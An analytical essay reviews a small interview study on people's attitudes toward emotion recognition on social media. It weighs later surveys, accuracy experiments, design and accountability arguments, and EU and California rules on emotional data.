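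Like the workplace paper, *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* relies on open-ended answers from 395 people, so the two may well share a sample, as the three interview papers do. It would be safer to count them as one survey about two subjects.

Roemmich and Andalibi used a more controlled design in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*. They wrote vignettes, short descriptions of a situation in which the researchers change one detail at a time. The 56 vignettes covered every combination of two settings (a workplace or health care), two kinds of data (such as a face, or text and voice) and 14 purposes. One sample of 300 people was nationally representative, and another of 385 came from minoritized groups.

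Suppose people accept software that reads a patient's face to help with a diagnosis, but reject it when it reads the patient's messages. The purpose and setting are the same, so the kind of data must account for the difference. The vignettes can support this sort of conclusion, which the 2019 interviews couldn't. But all 14 purposes in the vignettes are supposed to benefit the worker or patient, so they don't show how people would weigh a helpful use against the advertising that worried P7 and P9.

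Surveys have not yet tested several of the 2020 findings. None of the results above separates detecting a present feeling from predicting a future one, a difference that mattered to P4 and P13. They also don't show whether people mind an inference from their silence more than one from a plain statement. Only P10 raised the fear that a false emotional record could outlive its subject, though it is a good point. An attitude survey can't establish whether users would delete their accounts or post more vaguely. Researchers would have to follow people on a platform that had told them it was inferring their emotions.

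### How later papers cite the study

The two papers that reuse the interviews also show how citations can make a small study seem to carry more weight than it does. Roemmich and Andalibi write that Andalibi and Buss found people often had negative reactions, but don't mention that the study had 13 participants. They then group it with the survey by Ford and colleagues and with research on people with mental illness, and conclude that there is "an overall public distrust" of social media companies collecting emotional data. Larger surveys have since made a claim about public discomfort more reasonable, but the 13 interviews add very little support for it. Roemmich and Andalibi also describe their findings as building on the 2020 ones. The ideas do, but the evidence does not, because both sets of findings come from the same participants.

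The paper is also cited to support the claim that emotions are private. Grill and Andalibi cite it, again without the sample size, to say that people perceive emotions as private and personal when they deal with technology, which is a fair summary of what participants said. Roemmich and Andalibi go further and cite it to say that emotions *are* uniquely personal and private, and vulnerable to manipulation. Interviews can establish that P5 believed a person's feelings can be used to control them, but testing whether she was right would require experiments on behaviour.

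Grill and Andalibi also cite the paper in a more theoretical argument, that emotions are social and software can't simply sort them into categories. The sample size matters less for this argument, because P1's remark about the "million things in between" happy, sad and angry would be as good a reason to doubt a list of six emotions even if only P1 had thought of it. But the remark needs support from research on emotions.

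## What the authors concluded for design and policy

Andalibi and Buss argue that users should have a say in emotion recognition technology before its design is fixed, that someone should be held accountable for the harms participants described, and that researchers, companies and lawmakers should treat emotional data as sensitive. They did not set out to decide whether the technology should exist or how companies should design it.

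### Users as a relevant social group

The argument about timing comes from the sociology of technology. When a technology is new, different groups see different problems for it to solve, a stage called interpretive flexibility. In the usual example, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s because they were fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought them dangerous. Makers tried several designs, and by the end of the century most people had settled on the low bicycle with air-filled tyres. Andalibi and Buss use "stabilization" for the stage when several technologies address the problem, and "closure" for the point when the relevant social group considers it solved.

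Emotion recognition was still open in this sense in 2019. To an advertiser it was a way to time a pitch, to Facebook's engineers it was a way to find suicidal users, and to P3 it was like a stranger reading a therapist's notes. Andalibi and Buss argue that users can change a technology more easily at this stage than after closure. They thought little time was left, because one forecast put emotion recognition's peak between 2021 and 2024.

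Their paper also describes the forecast as a "plateau" two to five years away. The dates are the same, but a plateau suggests steady, ordinary use, while a peak may be followed by a decline. Either way, the deadline now looks too early. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Andalibi was still urging people to listen to those affected "before it is too late" and the technology enters the mainstream. The argument holds even if the date is wrong. Nobody can predict when closure will come, and if users wait until the harms are obvious, companies may already have built their products around one version.

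A bigger difficulty is that sociologists use "relevant social group" to describe whose views shape a technology, not whose views should. Advertisers are relevant to a social network because they pay for it. To conclude that users should be heard, Andalibi and Buss also need a moral premise, such as the idea that people who bear a technology's risks should have some control over it. Most readers will accept that premise, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should take priority when users disagree, as participants P3 and P8 did about accuracy.

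Andalibi and Buss write that developers must put the preferences and values of the people affected first. Most of their participants were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, which makes it hard to avoid the question of whether the technology should exist. A consultation that could change the design but never stop the project would not address P3's original objection. Andalibi came closer to the question in 2025, when she told technologists to ask whether emotion AI was really the solution to their problem.

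### What companies should answer for

Algorithmic accountability means assigning responsibility for how algorithms are made, their effects on society and the harm they may cause. Andalibi and Buss argue that for emotion recognition it must cover the risks participants named, including manipulation and false records. The usual check, which compares a program's errors across groups, is not enough, because a program without such bias could still feed P2 gloomy articles. The check is still worth making, since earlier research found that facial analysis software assigned Black people more negative emotions however much they smiled.

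A company is most likely to overlook the harm to people who leave. Someone with a stigmatized illness who stops posting because the platform infers her feelings may lose support she can't find anywhere else. Andalibi and Buss compare this to Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon, in which people can't tell whether anyone is watching them and so behave as if someone always is.

An audit of the software's output would miss people who have stopped posting because they know about the software, since they leave it nothing to analyse. To find out how many people do this, a platform could tell a random group of users about the software and compare how often they and other users post about painful experiences. Even this test would give the company an incentive to keep the software secret, because if people withdraw when they know about it, secrecy is the easiest way to reduce the harm. Holding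 companies responsible for withdrawal therefore makes sense only if they also have to disclose what they do.

Andalibi and Buss say much more about what someone should be accountable for than about who that should be. A platform might buy a classifier from another company and let advertisers use its results. If an advertisement then harms a user, the platform, the supplier and the advertiser can each blame the others. P3's complaint that "all" the accountability would be theirs would still apply.

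### Whether emotional data should count as sensitive

Earlier privacy research had found that people regard data about health, location, web browsing, age, finances and private communication as highly sensitive. Participants in this study talked about emotions in a similar way, and some objected to emotion recognition whatever its purpose. Andalibi and Buss conclude that emotional data needs "particular and explicit attention" in research and practice.

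People's feeling that something is sensitive is not enough to justify a law. People misjudge risks, and lawmakers don't simply follow their feelings. According to HKS Student Policy Review's *George Orwell’s Dystopian World is Coming to Life*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to a list of data types because of the risks they pose to people's rights and freedoms. The list includes health but omits emotions, location, browsing and age, all of which people call sensitive.

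When privacy is at stake, feeling violated is arguably part of the harm. If P11, a participant, feels violated and stops writing to his friends, he has lost something even if nobody misuses what the system inferred about his emotions. Participants also gave reasons to protect emotional data that don't depend on how anyone feels about it. If advertisers can use the data to target people at weak moments, that is a reason to protect it even for people who don't mind. Lawmakers can use people's attitudes to decide what to investigate, but evidence of misuse is a stronger basis for a law, especially since the groups most at risk aren't always the most uncomfortable.

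The authors' wide definition of emotional data is a more serious problem, because software can guess at the emotion in nearly every post. Andalibi's 2025 proposal is even wider, because it includes data that nobody can trace to a person and likes on posts about depression. If platforms had to ask special permission for all of this, users would probably click through the requests without reading them.

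Lawmakers could avoid much of this by protecting what platforms infer from a post rather than the post itself. If a program labeled the post "Off to work" as "probably sad," only the label would be treated as sensitive. This approach fits most of what participants said, because they had chosen to share their posts and objected to what the platform might do with them.

The wide definition still has some merit, because companies keep old posts and can run new software on them years later without anyone outside noticing. The student review argues for regulating the collection of emotional data, on the grounds that the wrong is the violation of mental privacy. But it mainly concerns software that reads faces, voices and bodies. A shop can avoid collecting such data by not using a camera that studies customers' faces, but a social network has to collect a post to show it to anyone.

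It is hard to defend protecting anonymous data on grounds of intimacy, and many of McStay's British respondents accepted emotion recognition if it was anonymous. The risk of manipulation is a better reason to protect such data. Even if Facebook's Australian research was anonymous, as the company said, a marketer could still use such research to work out when teenagers tend to feel low.

The protection given to "sensitive" data depends on the law. In California, people can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information to necessary purposes, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains. For example, if Facebook inferred that the invented interviewee was afraid from her post about losing her job, and that inference counted as sensitive, she could tell Facebook not to use it for advertising. Facebook could still show the post to her friends.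 But she would have to know about the inference and object to it. The GDPR is stricter because it bars companies from processing the types of data on its list unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Explicit consent would address P11's complaint about permission, but it might not be enough for Andalibi, who writes in *Interactions* that it is still unclear how people can give meaningful consent to emotion AI. If she is right, classifying the data as sensitive won't achieve much where the rules depend on consent, and lawmakers would have to forbid some uses outright.

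### Why better software may not be the answer

Andalibi and Buss argue that technology should acknowledge how complex people's emotions are, but that this doesn't necessarily mean building software that infers them more accurately. Two relevant recent experiments compare software's guesses with labels from the people who wrote the posts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked which emotions each of their posts expressed from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five large language models then tried to name the same emotions. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only for those who find most of the writer's emotions and add few wrong ones. The models scored 0.40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and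 readers who differed on at least two scored 0.28.

The models did better than similar readers because they missed fewer emotions. Averaged over the categories, they found 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, while similar readers found 29%. The models' guesses were no more reliable, since only 38% of the emotions named by either group were ones the author had marked. For grief and sadness, which matter most to a platform looking for people in distress, similar readers did as well as the models or better.

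Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, used only six emotions, which makes the task easier, and posts that combined text with an image. They gathered 7,200 posts from 1,101 people and asked three readers to judge each of 1,440 posts. The readers' majority verdict scored 0.48 against the posters' own labels, and a model trained on the other posts scored 0.51. The same model scored 0.50 from the text alone and 0.30 from the image alone. When the researchers swapped the images at random, its combined score hardly changed, which suggests that the images told it little about emotion beyond what was in the text.

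Readers also agreed with one another more than with the people who wrote the posts. For joy, the agreement score was 0.82 between pairs of readers and 0.58 between readers and authors. Developers often train and test software on readers' labels because they are cheap to collect. A program tested that way can look accurate because it has learned what other people would assume about a post, which may not be what its author meant.

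Both sets of scores are based on what authors said their posts expressed. If someone wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day, a program that labelled it "joy" would score well but be wrong about how the person felt. The best current models may well do better, though, because Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and Bagdon and colleagues used small ones.

The experiments also suggest that better guesses would require more information about users. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers needed to understand the event behind a post to interpret it accurately. Li and colleagues found that giving the models the author's demographic details improved their answers slightly. A platform that wanted to do better could therefore collect more about its users' lives, which is what many participants feared. This is good support for Andalibi and Buss, because respecting people's complexity can conflict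 with being accurate about it. Accuracy still matters to people such as P8, though, if a platform is going to use the software anyway.

It also matters whether critics object that the technology doesn't work or that nobody should use it. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the privacy group EPIC makes the first objection, among others, arguing that the tools rest on heavily criticized studies linking emotions to particular facial expressions. Better software weakens that objection but not P7's objection to prediction.

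Some people who build the technology think careful use can deal with many of these risks. Lovejoy, McDuff and colleagues proposed 12 guidelines for finding and reducing the risks of particular applications in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (2021). The group included Microsoft researchers and Rosalind Picard, who founded affective computing, the field from which emotion AI grew. They worried that tools once used by specialists had passed to people who often didn't know the tools' limits, sometimes in settings where mistakes could do harm.

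There is a good case for guidelines that judge each application separately, because emotion recognition has very different uses. Andalibi and Buss mention that it could help autistic people communicate. A person who chooses such a tool and can switch it off is in a different position from a teenager whose feed changes without her knowledge, and separate judgments can allow the first use without excusing the second. The weakness is that guidelines are voluntary. If a careful company follows them and drops a profitable use, a careless competitor can take it up. Guidelines also can't satisfy someone who objects to having their emotions inferred at all, however well the company manages the risks.

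### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Andalibi's article mistakenly dates the ban to 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

It would have helped few of the 13 participants with their worries, because they were talking about social media, which is neither a workplace nor a school. As *On manipulation by emotional AI* points out, the Act also defines emotion recognition by biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that analyzes only the words of a post falls outside this definition because the words are not biometric data, but software that analyzes a video of the same person saying them could fall within it.

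Outside workplaces and education, the Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk and requires those who use them to tell people they are in use. This would address P12's complaint about finding out later, but only for biometric systems. The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, whatever data they use, if they are likely to cause significant harm. The HKS Student Policy Review gives the example of a system that leads a recovering alcoholic to buy alcohol. According to the Review, the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary marketing, because it is hard to show in advance that a purchase will cause significant harm.

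The US federal government has done little. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) found only one substantive discussion of emotion AI in Congress after a hearing in 2020. Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science" in 2023 and supported the EU's proposed ban, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology defended some of it as "emerging experimental" work. When California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several AI laws on 30 September 2026, he criticized President Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

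One of those laws forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about" a person's emotional state, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* notes that California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027 for this one.

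The final text of the California law does not limit emotion recognition to biometric data and physical state, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect employees' "communications". It therefore appears to cover an employer who scans staff messages for signs of frustration, which the EU's definition would leave out. ABC News described the law as a ban on using biometric data to predict workers' emotions. That is closer to an early version of the bill, which did have the narrower definition, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

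The law also has limits. Employers can still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, and an employer might argue that watching for angry or exhausted staff serves that purpose. Some aircraft and defence work is exempt. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 for each violation, but lawmakers removed a clause that would have let employees sue, as the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. The law does make the employer liable for a breach, whoever supplied the software. It doesn't cover a social media company that infers its users' feelings, unless the company also does this to its own employees.

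Andalibi wants US law to go further than the EU's. She cites the 2020 paper in arguing that the law should treat emotional data as sensitive, and she also argues that privacy over one's emotions should be a civil right. This would suit participants who objected to emotion recognition whatever its purpose, since a company couldn't justify an intrusion just by showing that it was useful. She also wants regulation to cover settings the EU left out, including health care, where emotion AI could reduce patients' influence over their own treatment. The hard cases will be tools that help some patients, and a civil right would need exceptions for people who want them.

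Her proposal for patents is less convincing. She wants the US Patent and Trademark Office to ask applicants how they evaluated their technology, in which populations, and what they found. This could make useful evidence public. But a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention. A company whose application was rejected could still sell its software, and so could its competitors. She also suggests that the office require audits before deployment, which would address this problem but would turn the office into a safety regulator.

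In their 2025 survey paper, Andalibi and Shore Ingber again call for strong regulation to protect emotional data, according to UMSI News. Widespread discomfort is some reason for lawmakers to act even before researchers have measured the harm. But lawmakers can't tell from discomfort alone whether to ban a use, require consent or make companies disclose it, because a person who is uncomfortable with software reading her posts might be satisfied with any of the three.
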